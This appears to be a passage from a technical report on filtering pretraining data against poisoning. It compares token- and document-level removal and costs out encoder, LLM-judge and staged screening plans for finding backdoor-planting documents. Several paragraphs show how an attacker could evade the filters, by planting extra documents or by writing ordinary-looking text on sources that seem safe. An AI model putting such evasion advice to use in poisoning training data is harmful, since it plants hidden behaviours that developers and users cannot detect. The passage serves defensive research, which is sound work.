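Larger models may lose more from strict filtering. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared training on the best 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a collection, ranked by similarity to the tests. Keeping only the top 3% worked best with little computation, but milder filtering worked better as computation grew. A strict filter that looks harmless in a small test run could therefore limit the full-sized model's performance.

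Deleting only the suspicious passage would waste less text than deleting the whole document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this as a way to keep medical knowledge out of a model. When the researchers removed individual tokens, their largest models did as badly on medical text as models trained on unfiltered data with about a 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation to a 30th. Across the settings they tried, removing tokens also did less damage to other knowledge for the same effect on medicine. This approach would also suit a planted comment on an otherwise useful page, but it would work less well when the whole document is false or when nobody can tell which words cause the effect.

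### Three ways to spend 250 processor-hours

Suppose the developer has 250 processor-hours to find 250 altered documents among the billion. Suppose also that an encoder-based check catches 80% of altered documents and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, while the 8-billion-parameter judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%. These rates are optimistic, since the filters tested on ordinary-looking text did far worse.

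The developer could run the encoder on everything, which takes 140 hours, or spend all 250 hours running the judge on 22.5 million documents from high-risk sources, chosen without a content check. In a staged design, the encoder checks everything, and the judge uses the remaining 110 hours to examine the roughly 10 million documents the encoder flags.

| Plan | Altered documents found | False flags | Review at one minute per flag |
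|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder on everything | 200 | 10 million | 167,000 hours |
| Judge on high-risk sources, if they contain all 250 | 225 | 22,500 | 375 hours |
| Judge on high-risk sources, if they contain 25 | about 23 | 22,500 | 375 hours |
| Encoder on everything, then judge | 180 | 10,000 | 167 hours |

Running only the encoder makes sense if the developer deletes every flagged document without review. That would remove 1% of the collection and leave 50 altered documents. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their simple backdoor, so the deletion might defeat such an attack. But an attacker who expected this could plant 1,250 documents, and 250 would remain.

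The choice between the other two plans depends on how well the developer can guess where the attack came from. Let $q$ be the share of altered documents in the high-risk sources, $r_1$ the encoder's recall and $r_2$ the judge's. The judge finds a share $qr_2$ of the altered documents if the developer selects by source, and $r_1r_2$ in the staged design. Selecting by source therefore finds more whenever $q > r_1$, whatever the judge's recall. Since the encoder's recall here is 80%, the high-risk sources would need to contain more than 80% of the altered documents. That is plausible if the attacker could post only in comment sections, but not if the attacker could have used any site.

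If the encoder catches only 5% of altered documents, as may happen when the text looks ordinary, the staged design finds about 11 of the 250, because the second stage can't recover documents that the first one missed. Selecting by source would then be better even if the high-risk sources contained only a tenth of the altered documents. O'Brien and colleagues could rely on a first stage with 98% recall because text about dangerous biology uses distinctive words, but poisoned documents may not share any such words.

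The staged design also depends on how much the first check passes on. If the encoder costs $c_1$ per document, the judge costs $c_2$ and the encoder flags a share $s$, the average cost per document is

$$c_1 + s c_2$$

The judge has 80 times as many parameters as the encoder. If 1% of documents are flagged, the audit takes 1.8 times as much compute as running the encoder alone. If 8.4% are flagged, the share that the term search in *Deep Ignorance* sent to the next stage, it takes 7.7 times as much, or nearly 1,100 processor-hours.

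The estimate of 10,000 false flags depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the documents that had already confused the encoder, instead of 0.1%, there would be 100,000 false flags, which would take about 1,700 hours to review. A short trial on a random sample of flagged documents would reveal this problem before the developer committed the whole budget.

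A developer who doesn't know whether $q$ or $r_1$ is larger could split the judge's 110 hours between five million documents from high-risk sources and the five million that the encoder scores as most suspicious. To avoid both selections, an attacker would have to use a source that looks safe and write text that looks ordinary. Each selection would be smaller than if it had all the hours, so the developer would find fewer documents than with the better plan alone but would be less likely to miss nearly all of them.
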